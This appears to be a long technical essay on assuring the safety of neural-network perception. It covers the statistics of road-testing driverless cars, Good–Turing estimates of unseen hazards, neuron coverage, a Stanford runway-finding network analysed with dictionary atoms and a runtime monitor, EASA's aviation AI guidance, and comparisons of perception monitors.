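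The SOTIF process can readily use a potential flaw found by internal analysis. The stripe feature would go onto the clause 7 list as a potential functional insufficiency, the test team would vary the road markings under clause 10, and ordinary test results would show whether the insufficiency is real. It is much harder to use an analysis that finds no flaws. Clause 11 requires an evaluation of the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios, and a clean result can't be converted into a failure rate unless someone also knows how often the method misses existing flaws.

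## What testing can show about rare hazards, and what it leaves open

A long drive without a dangerous failure is evidence even about hazards that nobody has thought of, because the car will encounter them whether or not anyone has listed them. It also gives developers a number they need to evaluate residual risk under clause 11 of ISO 21448.

Suppose a car has the same small probability p of a dangerous event in every mile, and that what happens in one mile has no influence on the next. The chance of driving n miles without an event is

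(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. Setting the chance at 5% gives pn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a car drives n miles without an event, the 95% upper limit on its event rate is about 3/n per mile. A million event-free miles, for example, support a claim of fewer than three events per million miles. The 95% means that a car with a higher rate would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of driving that far without one. It isn't the probability that this car's rate is below the limit, because that also depends on what there was reason to believe about the car before the test.

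*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the calculation to deaths on American roads. The rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a car would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

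Most good cars would fail this test. A car exactly as safe as the average human driver has a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. A car twice as safe has a 22% chance, and even one that is ten times as safe has only 74%. Kalra and Paddock therefore also worked out how far a fleet would have to drive if some failures occur:

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
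|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than this, from a clean run | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row gives the distance a car that really is 20% better must drive to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. Injuries and crashes are common enough to measure, but no test fleet could drive far enough to measure deaths.

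The calculation also depends on the test miles being representative of the car's later driving. A hundred thousand laps of one quiet block would satisfy the formula but provide almost no evidence about how the car would drive in the rest of the city.

### When the software changes

The n in 3/n is the number of miles driven by one system with one value of p. An update can change p, so strictly speaking the count restarts from zero after each update.

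Suppose a developer drives 275 million miles without a death but releases new software every 25 million miles. The total matches RAND's figure, but each of the eleven versions, judged only on its own miles, has an upper limit of 12 deaths per 100 million miles, eleven times the human rate. The developer can add the miles together only by arguing that no update made anything worse.

For conventional software, an engineer can support that argument by tracing which functions an edit affects, but nobody can do that for a retrained network. Each fix for a failure also restarts the count because it produces a new version. Kalra and Paddock note that as cars improve, developers will need many millions of miles to verify each change statistically.

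### The chance of meeting something new

The 3/n limit treats all dangerous events alike. A developer may also want to know how much of the world the test has missed, and there is an old method for estimating this. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before:

chance of a new kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) ÷ (number of observations)

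Suppose a test fleet records 50,000 encounters with pedestrians, and the team sorts them into kinds, such as "adult on a crosswalk" or "child stepping out between parked cars". If 25 kinds occurred exactly once, the estimated chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is 25/50,000, or one in 2,000. At that rate, a car that meets 500 pedestrians a day would meet a new kind about every four days.

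This works because an encounter removed at random from the 50,000 can stand in for the next one on the road. Its kind will be missing from the other 49,999 only if that kind occurred exactly once, and the chance of picking such an encounter is 25 in 50,000.

That substitution is valid only if the next encounter comes from the same mix as the earlier ones, and on real roads it often doesn't. Fleets expand to new cities, winter arrives, and people start riding vehicles that didn't exist when the test began. The National Academies call such settings "open worlds", in which a system encounters new objects even inside its intended operating conditions.

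The encounters should also be independent. If the fleet passes a carnival, it may record forty people in costume in one afternoon. Costumes then count as a kind seen forty times, although the fleet came across them only once. Such clustering lowers the number of kinds seen once, so the estimate is too low.

*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2019) proves that no method can estimate the probability of unseen outcomes to within a given percentage without some assumption about how the probabilities are distributed. A developer may be able to establish that new kinds of outcome turn up less than once in a thousand encounters. But safety targets are much stricter, and at such low rates the difference between one in a million and one in a hundred million matters a great deal.

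The estimate also depends on how the team defines a kind. A person with an umbrella at dusk could be its own kind, or an instance of "umbrella" or of "dusk". Finer categories produce more kinds seen only once, which raises the estimate. Most new kinds will be harmless, so a developer would rather count kinds of failure, but that requires someone to know which failures belong together.

### One cause or a thousand

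Koopman, who helped write UL 4600, has argued since 2018 that testing a car and fixing its failures may never make it safe enough, even if every fix works. His argument depends on how many causes the failures have.

Suppose two cars each have a dangerous failure once in 10,000 km on average. Each drives 100,000 km, so each should have about ten failures. A single fault causes all of the first car's failures, so the risk is gone once its engineers fix that fault.

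The second car has 1,000 faults, each of which causes a failure once in 10 million km. The total rate is the same, but the ten failures almost certainly come from ten different faults. Fixing all ten leaves 990, so the failure rate falls by about 1%, from once in 10,000 km to once in 10,100 km. The engineers would have to drive about 7 million km to remove half the risk and 23 million km to remove 90% of it, assuming every fix works the first time and breaks nothing else.

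Koopman's version, in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), uses larger numbers. Surprises occur once in a million miles, and the developer tests for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each appears about ten times during testing. If there are 100,000 kinds, only 1% of them appear, and fixing them all increases the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. An earlier post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), calls this process of testing and fixing "drive/fail/fix". "Heavy tail" means a distribution in which a great many rare events together make up a large part of the total.

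Good–Turing estimation can distinguish the two cars. The first car has one kind of failure, seen ten times, and none seen just once, so the estimated rate of new kinds is zero. The second has ten kinds, each seen once in 100,000 km, so the estimated rate is one per 10,000 km. That equals its original failure rate, so the fixes have achieved almost nothing. The engineers can make these estimates only if they can tell whether ten failures have one cause or ten.

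Nobody has shown how heavy the tail is on real roads. Koopman's slide on the subject is headed "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)". Koopman wrote in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026) that companies, after spending tens of billions of dollars, have realised there are too many unusual cases to catch them all. Koopman thinks the useful question is whether they can catch enough of them to make the remaining risk tolerable, and that getting there is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. The article also warns that retraining on a known problem sometimes fails to fix it, which would make the second car's prospects even worse.

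### Simulation and chosen scenarios

Road testing is slow because most miles are uneventful, so developers can save time by testing mainly the difficult situations. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists the forms of testing that ISO 21448 describes. Engineers can run the driving software on simulated inputs, feed simulated signals to the car's real computer, or test the whole vehicle.

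Suppose a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars at night once in every 50,000 km of driving. A simulator can stage this 10,000 times in a day, with different distances, speeds and clothing. If the car hits the pedestrian in 30 of the runs, its failure rate in this scenario is 0.3%, or one collision in about 17 million km of ordinary driving. A fleet would have to drive 500 million km to see 30 such collisions on the road.

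To estimate the total risk, developers add up the scenarios:

total rate = f₁q₁ + f₂q₂ + … + fₖqₖ

Here f is how often a scenario occurs per kilometre, and q is the share of runs in which the car fails. Errors in either number carry over into the sum. The frequencies come from road data, which include few examples of rare scenarios. The failure rates come from rendered images, and a network may respond differently to a rendered pedestrian than to a real one. The biggest problem for unknown hazards is that the sum leaves out any scenario missing from the list, however dangerous it is.

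In his slides, Koopman makes the same complaint about simulators and test tracks, that each "only tests things you have thought of". This slightly understates what simulation can do, because software can combine the factors engineers choose in ways that no engineer considered. Ten factors with five settings each give almost 10 million combinations, but these still leave out any factor that nobody thought to vary.

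Faster testing doesn't remove the statistical problem either. Kodiak, which develops driverless trucks, says that showing by brute force that severe collisions are extremely rare would take an infeasible number of tests, on the road or in simulation. When evidence is lacking, the company rates its trucks as less safe, which encourages its engineers to explore scenarios they have tested little.

Simulation can also replay real crashes. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own system. The system avoided all of the fatal collisions when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the system doesn't make the mistakes that kill people today. The test can't reveal mistakes that only a neural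 network would make, because human driving caused all the crashes in the sample.

### What 271 million driverless miles can resolve

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, with trained people behind the wheel. By the end of June 2026, that fleet's successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, about 51 million of them since the end of March.

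At that mileage, even fairly serious outcomes are measurable. Waymo compares its crashes with a benchmark for human drivers on the same kinds of street in the same cities, and finds 82% fewer crashes with any injury. It finds 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, which implies about three crashes against an expected 58. Chance could not plausibly explain a gap of that size. Waymo counts 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, against an expected 93.

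Critics can point out that Waymo chose the method and that many of its cars travel empty, which leaves fewer people in them to be injured. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of its miles in California now carry no passenger. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which an airbag deployed are also down, by 82%. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (TechSpot, 2026) describes an independent study of roughly 50 million miles that found a smaller but still large difference: 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's own comparison leaves out freeways and covers five cities that get no significant snow.

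Waymo's data do not yet establish its rate of fatal crashes. Its total mileage is now close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes one unchanging system with no deaths, and Waymo pools many versions of its software and hardware. Alongside its data through March 2026, the company said it had too few miles to report fatal crashes as a separate category. It also said that splitting the miles by version would weaken the statistics, and that its confidence in a new release comes from a safety case and pre-deployment tests.

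The same limit applies to checking one release on the road. The fleet drives about 17 million miles a month and has about 11 injury crashes. If an update doubled that rate, the company would notice, because there would be about 23 in a month. Serious crashes occur only about once in five months, so an update could double their rate without anyone noticing for years.

Waymo argues that its crash rates could not be so low if its cars were unable to handle most of the challenges a driver meets in a lifetime. That seems right, and it counts against the most pessimistic version of the heavy-tail argument, at least for these cities. But cars with a low crash rate can still have a serious flaw. A flaw that causes one fatal crash every 300 million miles, on average, would have had a 40% chance of causing none in Waymo's 271 million. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so if every car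 had the flaw, it would cause about 10,000 fatal crashes a year.

### Neuron coverage

Researchers have tried before to use a network's internals to judge whether testing was complete. The idea came from ordinary software, where engineers measure which lines and branches of the code their tests have run, as DO-178C requires for airborne software. These measurements don't help with a neural network, because almost any image runs all of its code.

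In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao, Yang and Jana instead proposed measuring neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold. If the tests activate 288 of a layer's 384 neurons, coverage is 75%, and the other 96 might produce untested behaviour.

*DeepXplore* also included a method for generating tests. The method altered an image, for example by darkening it, until one of several networks trained for the same task disagreed with the others and inactive neurons became active. It found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One driving network steered correctly on the original image but towards a guard rail on a slightly darker copy.

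The errors were real, but they didn't prove that coverage was a good guide, because the search also looked for disagreement directly. Li, Ma, Xu and Cao made this objection in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019). They argued that the successes credited to high coverage more likely came from the search for adversarial inputs, which are images altered to fool a network. With natural images, they found no strong correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of its images that the network got wrong.

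Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues strengthened the case against coverage as a testing goal in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They added a term to existing attack algorithms that rewarded activating more neurons. The tests with higher coverage found fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the network towards a narrower range of answers.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2023) replaces the count of single neurons with a measure of how a whole layer's outputs are distributed, and reports that this measure tracks the diversity of a test set better. But no such measure gives an assessor a percentage at which testing is complete. The National Academies say that verification of large networks still has to rely on testing that covers the operating conditions.

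The crosswalk detector suggests why counting activated neurons doesn't work. A test set of crosswalks, pedestrians and empty streets could activate every neuron without ever showing a pedestrian on a street with no stripes. Full coverage would not reveal the fault, which lies in how the network combines what it represents. A neuron also often responds to several unrelated things, so activating it once doesn't test everything it does. Counting atoms from a sparse dictionary would deal with this second problem but not the first.

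### What an internal analysis would have to add

Internal analysis can't reduce the 275 million miles of road testing, since it doesn't count failures. It could help determine whether many rare failures have a common cause, which is the part of the problem that road testing handles worst.

Koopman's team found such a cause in an early perception system. The system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training images included no rain and no construction zones. A test log might record a child in a raincoat, a road worker and a cyclist in a safety vest as three unrelated failures, each seen once, even though all three had the same cause.

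The second car in the heavy-tail example shows how much this could help. Suppose its 1,000 rare scenarios come from only 20 features that the network misuses, with 50 scenarios for each. Each feature then causes a failure once in 200,000 km, and a 100,000 km test has a 39% chance of exposing any given one. Engineers who traced each failure to its feature and repaired the feature would remove about 39% of the risk, compared with 1% if they repaired only the scenarios they had seen.

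The benefit depends on the figure of 20, which is invented. If the 1,000 failures have 1,000 different causes, no analysis can reduce them to fewer. The repair also has to work on the feature itself, and Koopman's warning about retraining applies here too. A person might also spot the yellow clothing by comparing the failure images. Looking inside the network is most useful where the common factor is hard to see or where there are too few failures to compare.

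Once an analyst proposes yellow clothing as the cause, ordinary tests can confirm it and measure how many more people the system misses when they wear yellow. Road data on how many people wear yellow would then give yellow clothing's share of the risk.

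## A runway-finding network analysed and monitored from the inside

An aircraft can work out its position from a camera image of a runway if a system first finds the runway's corners. Valentin and colleagues, at Stanford University, trained a network to find them and then looked inside it for evidence that a certification reviewer could use. They sorted the network's features into those that belong to the task and those that don't, estimated how much the output relies on each group, and built a runtime monitor from the features. This is an unusually direct attempt to use internal analysis in certification, but its tests were easier to pass than they look.

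### Four corners in a small image

The network takes one image from the approach and returns the positions of four keypoints, typically the corners of the runway. Other software calculates the camera's position from these keypoints and the runway's known geometry. The camera is often several kilometres away, so the runway may be less than ten pixels wide. An error of more than two pixels can then shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the line of approach.

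The images come from LARDv2, a collection of runway approaches drawn from the flight simulator X-Plane, Google Earth Studio, and satellite pictures from ArcGIS and Bing Maps. The team cropped each image to a 224 by 224 pixel window containing the runway, assuming that an earlier stage of the system has roughly located it. About 64% of the images show airports with parallel runways, which makes the target runway ambiguous. The team identified the target in these images by painting a small square in the top-left corner, coloured red for the left runway, blue for the right and green for the centre.

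The network is DINOv2-S, a general-purpose vision transformer that the team trained further on runways. An output stage, or head, turns the network's 256 patch vectors into positions. For each keypoint the head has a vector w of 384 weights, one for each number in a patch vector z, and the dot product w·z gives every patch a score. An operation called softmax converts the 256 scores into positive weights that add up to one:

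αₚ = exp(w·zₚ) ÷ (sum of exp(w·z) over all patches)

The predicted position is the average of the patch centres, weighted by α. Suppose two neighbouring patches, whose centres are 14 pixels apart, get weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and the others get zero. The prediction then lies 3.5 pixels from the first centre, so the network can place a corner much more precisely than to the nearest patch centre.

The head has 1,536 weights, 384 for each of the four keypoints, which is very few for a neural network. The team kept it this small on purpose. Because the head only takes a weighted average, it can do little computation of its own, so the patch vectors must already contain the information about where the runway is, and an analyst can study those alone. Most object detectors have larger heads, so the same analysis would explain less of what they do.

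The median error on test images was 1.9 pixels. The mean was 4.4 because a minority of images, many with hidden or cut-off runways, had much larger errors. The team also trained the same design from random starting weights, without the general-purpose pretraining. That network did about as well on the training images, but its median error on test images was 3.2 pixels and its mean error 7.4. One network is clearly more accurate on new images than the other, so the pair is useful for checking any internal measure of trustworthiness.

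### Content and style

The team used K-SVD to learn a dictionary of 512 atoms, with at most eight atoms per patch vector. They fitted it to five vectors from each of the 47,472 test images: the four patches that mattered most to the head and one vector that summarises the whole image. Using every patch would have filled the dictionary with atoms for fields and sky. The dictionary explains more than 90% of the variance in held-out vectors of this kind. The analysis doesn't cover the remaining variance, which the head can still use.

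The next step is to work out which atoms concern runways. Valentin and colleagues call an atom contentful if it responds to something intrinsic to the task, such as a runway edge, and stylistic if it responds to incidental appearance, such as colour grading or haze. They use the four image sources to tell the two apart. A runway has edges in all four, whereas a particular grass texture may occur in only one simulator.

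For each atom, they first calculate its activation rate in each source, which is the share of patches where the atom is active. They then divide the standard deviation of the four rates by their mean. The result, the coefficient of variation, is small if the atom is about equally active everywhere. Two atoms with invented rates illustrate the calculation:

| | X-Plane | Google Earth | ArcGIS | Bing Maps | Mean | Coefficient of variation |
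|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Atom A** | 4% | 5% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 0.14 |
| **Atom B** | 16% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 5% | 1.27 |

Finally, they label atoms with coefficients below the median contentful and those with coefficients above it stylistic. Atom A would almost certainly count as contentful and atom B as stylistic.

To check whether the labels make sense, the team looked at the patches that most strongly activated some of the atoms. The contentful atoms responded to threshold markings, tarmac edges and the horizon, while the stylistic atoms responded to rendering artefacts and textures. This is reassuring, but the team shows only four atoms of each kind and describes the selection as "slightly curated".

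Valentin and colleagues propose that developers must at least show that a network separates content from style before anyone can assure it. Splitting the atoms at the median cannot show this, because half of them fall below the median in any network, including one that has learned only the quirks of four image sources. The evidence for a real separation has to come from the pictures.

The problem is worse for hazards that nobody has thought of, because the method measures whether a feature is stable across image sources, and a spurious correlation can be perfectly stable. In the earlier crosswalk example, crosswalks would appear at similar rates in street images from four sources, so the stripe atom would count as contentful and the detector would look sound. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that if all four sources show clear skies, an atom that responds to clear sky will pass as content.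 Reviewers might disagree even about the horizon, which the team treats as part of the task, since hills or haze can hide it.

The opposite mistake is also possible. A painted marking that only the sharpest image source resolves would look stylistic, although pilots use it. The split can still reveal that a network relies on something peculiar to one source. This fault is common in networks trained on simulated images, and finding it would be useful to a developer.

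### How much the output relies on each atom

The small head makes it possible to estimate each atom's importance from the weights. If atom j has strength xⱼ in a patch, it adds xⱼ(w·dⱼ) to that patch's score for a keypoint. There are four keypoints, so multiplying the atom by the head's full weight matrix W gives four such numbers per unit of strength. The team takes the length of this list of four, ‖Wdⱼ‖, and multiplies it by the atom's average strength over all patches of all images:

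reliance on atom j = ‖Wdⱼ‖ × E|xⱼ|

Suppose that one unit of a tarmac-edge atom adds 1 to the score for each of the four keypoints, so its effect is (1, 1, 1, 1), which has length 2. If the atom is active in 5% of patches, with an average strength of 3 when active, E|x| is 0.15 and its reliance is 2 × 0.15 = 0.30. One unit of a haze atom adds only 0.25 to each score, which gives a length of 0.5. If it is active in 20% of patches, with an average strength of 1 when active, its reliance is 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10. If the network had only these two atoms, 75% of its reliance would be on content.

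The score was 82% for the real network, averaged over five training runs, and 80% for the network trained from scratch. This difference is well within the variation between runs, so Valentin and colleagues say the score cannot explain why one network is so much more accurate than the other.

This result matters to an assessor because the two networks rely on content to the same degree, yet one has a median error well above the two pixels at which position errors become large. A high reliance score therefore can't replace evidence that a network will be accurate on new images. It might still be a minimum requirement that both networks meet, which is roughly how the team presents it. Supporting that reading would require a bad network that fails the requirement, such as one deliberately trained to depend on the look of a single simulator.

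It is also unclear how far 82% exceeds the share expected by chance. That share is probably above 50%, even though half the atoms are contentful, because an atom's activation rate affects both whether it counts as contentful and how much the head relies on it. An atom whose average rate is above 25% cannot belong to only one of the four sources, so very active atoms tend to be classed as contentful, and their activity raises their reliance whatever weights the head gives them. Repeating the calculation with random head weights would show how much of the 82% comes from this effect.

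The score can also differ a lot from an atom's effect on the output. Softmax responds only to differences between the patches' scores. If haze covers the whole image and the haze atom adds the same amount to all 256 scores, the predicted corner doesn't move, but the formula still counts the atom. In this case the error makes the network look worse than it is.

An error in the opposite direction matters more for safety. The formula averages over every patch of every image, so a feature that appears in one image in 10,000 gets a reliance score close to zero, even if it moves a corner by 50 pixels when it appears. These rare features are also the ones that testing is most likely to miss.

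Ablating atoms would address most of these objections, because it would show directly how far the corners move when a given atom is removed. It would take little compute here, since only the head's 1,536 weights come after the patch vectors. The team did not ablate any atoms and lists this as future work.

### A monitor that checks for runway features

The network returns four positions for any image, even one of a forest, so the team's monitor flags images that lack the features the network needs. Valentin and colleagues call such images out-of-model-scope.

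The monitor begins by averaging the patch vectors, using the head's own weights α, so that the patches with the most influence on the prediction count most. It expresses this average as a sum of at most eight atoms and records only which atoms are active: aⱼ is 1 if atom j is active and 0 otherwise. A logistic regression then turns the record into a probability that the image is in scope:

p = σ(b + β₁a₁ + β₂a₂ + … + β₅₁₂a₅₁₂), where σ(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

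The team requires the constant b to be zero or negative and every weight β to be zero or positive. An active atom can therefore raise the trust score the monitor gives an image but never lower it. A penalty on the sum of the weights pushes most of them to exactly zero.

An invented monitor might have b = −2 and three atoms: threshold markings (weight 1.5), tarmac edges (1.2) and the horizon (0.9). If all three are active, the sum is 1.6 and the probability is 83%. If only the horizon atom is active, the sum is −1.1 and the probability is 25%. If none is active, the probability is 12%. An engineer can see from the atoms and their weights why the monitor rejected an image, which is hard to do with most alternative monitors.

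The real monitor used 34 of the 512 atoms, 78% of them contentful. Its AUROC was 0.96, where guessing would give 0.5, meaning a randomly chosen in-scope image scored higher than a randomly chosen out-of-scope one 96% of the time.

The meaning of this number depends on the out-of-scope images, which the team made by cropping the same pictures so that all four corners of the runway lay outside the window. Some of these crops may show a stretch of tarmac, but none contains a whole runway, whereas every in-scope image does. The result therefore shows that the monitor can detect whether the runway is in the picture, which would be useful if the earlier stage cropped the wrong part of the image.

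But it is an easier task than the one that motivated the monitor. Valentin and colleagues wanted to catch images that look valid and produce a confident answer even though the relevant features did not activate. Their test includes no images chosen for that failure. It also counts every image with a runway as in scope, however badly the network did on it. Half of the test images have an average error above 1.9 pixels, which is close to the point at which the team considers errors serious. The monitor learned to accept all of these that were in its training data. A more relevant test would measure how well the monitor separates accurate predictions from inaccurate ones.

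The team fitted the dictionary to test images from the same pool that later supplied the monitor's in-scope examples. The dictionary has only 512 atoms for 237,000 vectors, so memorisation is unlikely to explain a result as high as 0.96, but an assessor would still want to see the monitor tested on images of airports that played no part in building it.

The team also did not run another monitor on the same images. A very simple one might do well, because the head's weights may well spread over many patches instead of settling on a few when there is no runway to find, and software could measure that spread without any dictionary. Until somebody tries this, the case for using atoms rests on their readability rather than on greater accuracy.

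Valentin and colleagues note that they studied one task and one network design. Their next steps include checking how much of the network's representation the dictionary covers, testing whether retraining produces the same atoms, and combining the monitor with calculated limits on the position error. The most valuable next step may be a formal specification of which atoms should be contentful for a given task, which would also remove the need for the median. Reviewers could then ask about any influential atom that isn't in the specification, much as they ask about a line of aircraft software that can't be traced to a requirement.

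### What EASA's guidance asks for

Valentin and colleagues argue that their work supplies evidence Europe's aviation regulator already requires. Their argument depends on taking the term "situation representation" in the regulator's guidance to mean the features inside the network.

The guidance, a concept paper on machine learning that EASA published in March 2024, calls for monitoring of inputs and outputs. Under objective EXP-05, the system should be able to check whether its inputs lie within the operational design domain (ODD), in both range and distribution. Under EXP-06 and EXP-07, it should be able to make similar checks on whether its outputs stay within set limits for performance and confidence.

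"Situation representation" comes from a different chapter, on teamwork between people and machines. EASA defines it as "the machine equivalent of situation awareness", and says that it avoided the word "awareness" so as not to personify AI. The term covers the state of the aircraft, its surroundings and the human user, together with processing that helps to predict what will happen next. Valentin and colleagues cite three objectives from that chapter:

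- HF-01 asks for a system that can build its own situation representation. The accompanying advice is about giving it the right aircraft data for long enough, and enough computing power to process them.
- HF-03 asks for a system that can support an awareness of the situation that it shares with the user.
- HF-05 asks for a system that can recognise when a strategy is suboptimal in a complex situation and argue for a better one.

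All three describe something like a good co-pilot, who knows the fuel state and the weather and speaks up when the captain's plan is poor. None mentions a network's layers or activations. A runway-finding network could contribute one measurement to such a system's picture of the situation, but its patch vectors would not represent the whole situation.

The objectives also apply to relatively few systems. EASA divides AI into levels according to how it shares work with people. Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 works in a team with one, and Level 3 acts with little or no human supervision. According to a note in the chapter, the objectives apply to Level 2B, where a person and a machine collaborate and can renegotiate who does what. The paper's example is a virtual co-pilot for an aircraft with a single human pilot. A display that points out other aircraft to the crew is an example of Level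 1A, the lowest level in the paper, and a display that points out the runway seems to belong there too.

Internal analysis fits better under objectives EXP-02 and EXP-03 of the same document, which concern explanations for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators. EASA expects such explanations to be needed at every level. They should help to detect remaining bias in the trained model and to show the "absence of unintended behaviours". EASA concedes that its learning-assurance process may not by itself make the inner design of a neural network transparent enough.

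EASA gives some methods as examples. One is to find the inputs that most strongly activate part of a network, which is how the Stanford team examined its atoms. Saliency maps are also on the list, and the applicant chooses the method. An applicant could therefore offer an analysis of features under the guidance, but the guidance doesn't demand one, and the applicant could meet the objective without it.

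Whichever objective applies, EASA says it will at first accept machine learning only in components below the top two assurance levels for aircraft equipment, which cover failures with catastrophic or hazardous effects. Those two levels would probably cover a camera system that was the only means of guiding an airliner to the ground, but might not cover one that the crew used as a cross-check.

The concept paper is not law, and EASA is still developing the rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the public had three months to comment. A further proposal, due in 2026, would add the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory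 proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) listed the November proposal and a proposed third issue of the concept paper, dated 3 June, among its recent work, but did not list the further proposal. That month, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving towards requirements for particular areas. A developer who wants approval before the rules are final has to agree on project-specific conditions with the agency, and the concept paper can serve as a starting point for them.

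### Other runtime monitors

Valentin and colleagues present out-of-model-scope detection as a new idea, but Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) had already used the name for something slightly different. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, it means detecting any input on which the model's answer is wrong. They were objecting to a large body of research on out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs unlike the training data.

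They object that a network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on one much like those it has seen. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that a network usually gets some examples wrong even in its training set. Guérin and colleagues found that very good results at spotting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety, and argued that researchers should judge a monitor by the wrong answers it discards. The crosswalk detector supports their case because it fails on streets that look familiar. The runway monitor's 0.96 does not meet their standard because the test did not score the monitor against the network's actual errors.

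Several older kinds of monitor also read a network's internals. One kind records which neurons in a layer are active as a string of ones and zeros, and stores the strings that the training images produce. It raises an alarm when a new image produces an unfamiliar string. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka proposed a monitor based on activation patterns in 2019 and judged it by whether it caught the network's errors.

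Another kind of monitor measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the features normally vary, so a deviation of 5 is unusual in a direction where the usual spread is 1 but not where it is 10. Nearest-neighbour monitors instead measure the distance to the most similar training examples. Distance-based monitors can detect that an image is unusual but can't identify which expected feature is missing. Valentin and colleagues see their own monitor as a supplement to them.

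Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared three monitors on a similar runway task and scored them against real errors. They used an earlier version of the runway dataset and YOLOv5-n, a small object detector that draws a box around the runway. By their strict standard for a correct box, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 test images.

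Their ODD monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the normal range for a landing. The input monitor measures an image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and entropy (roughly, its complexity), and rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images. The internal monitor reads the values in the network's last layer before the output. It learns ranges for these values from the training images that the detector got right, and rejects a detection whose values fall outside them.

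| Monitor | Wrong answers rejected (% of all images) | Right answers rejected (% of all images) | Share of rejected answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| Input | 4.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Internal | 4.0 | 6.6 | 38% |
| All three together | 9.7 | 31.1 | 24% |

The last column follows from the other two. Rejecting images at random would give about 20% in that column, which is the detector's overall error rate. On these ordinary images, the ODD and input monitors did hardly better. The internal monitor did nearly twice as well as chance but still missed four-fifths of the errors. Together, the three monitors caught about half of the errors and needlessly rejected nearly a third of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that such losses are too high for safety-critical use.

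They then degraded the images with blur, fog, glare and noise, and the ranking changed. Under the heaviest noise, the detector was wrong on 82% of images. The input monitor rejected every image, while the internal monitor caught only about one error in 17. Whatever disturbs a network's features can also disturb a monitor that reads them. But the input monitor also rejected nearly every image under the lightest noise, although the detector was right on 68% of them.

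These figures suggest how much harder a monitor's task becomes when it has to find a network's mistakes on pictures that contain a runway. They cannot be compared directly with the Stanford monitor's 0.96, because the networks, images and definitions of failure all differ.

Runways are also a favourable case for any monitor, because the crew knows that one should be in view and the navigation system also indicates this. The internal monitor in this comparison would not help detect a missed pedestrian, because it examines only the features of objects that the detector reports.

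In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) tried to get readable explanations without examining the network's internals. They object that monitors that read neurons don't account for retraining, which can change what the neurons do. Their own monitor learns the combinations of driving conditions, such as weather, road type, time of day and image contrast, in which a detector tends to miss objects. It uses fuzzy rules, so a scene can partly belong to a category.

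The monitor was trained on a set of American driving images. It found ten typical combinations and marked two as unreliable, one of which was a city street on a clear night with a very dark, low-contrast image. Engineers can copy such a rule straight into the description of an ODD, as the three researchers did.

It was much less effective as a runtime monitor. Salvi and colleagues report in their summary that it improved safety more than rival monitors while keeping the system available, but their tables support only the claim about availability. The fuzzy monitor wrongly rejected 1.4% of images and caught about one in 24 of those with a missed object. A monitor that gave random answers caught about half, but needlessly rejected 24% of all images.

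The fuzzy monitor caught none of the misses that could have led to hitting a stopped car ahead, but there were only about 11 such images, too few to estimate its true rate reliably. A neural network trained for the same job caught most of them, but it also needlessly rejected 77% of images. Salvi and colleagues attribute their monitor's small gains to the ODD, which had already excluded the worst conditions. Yet the detector still missed an object in about 41% of the remaining images, so the monitor had many misses left to catch.

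The comparison between monitors is rough. The errors a monitor catches and the errors it misses should add up to the detector's error rate, which does not depend on the monitor. In the published results, this total varies from 40% to 47% across monitors, so small differences between them mean little.

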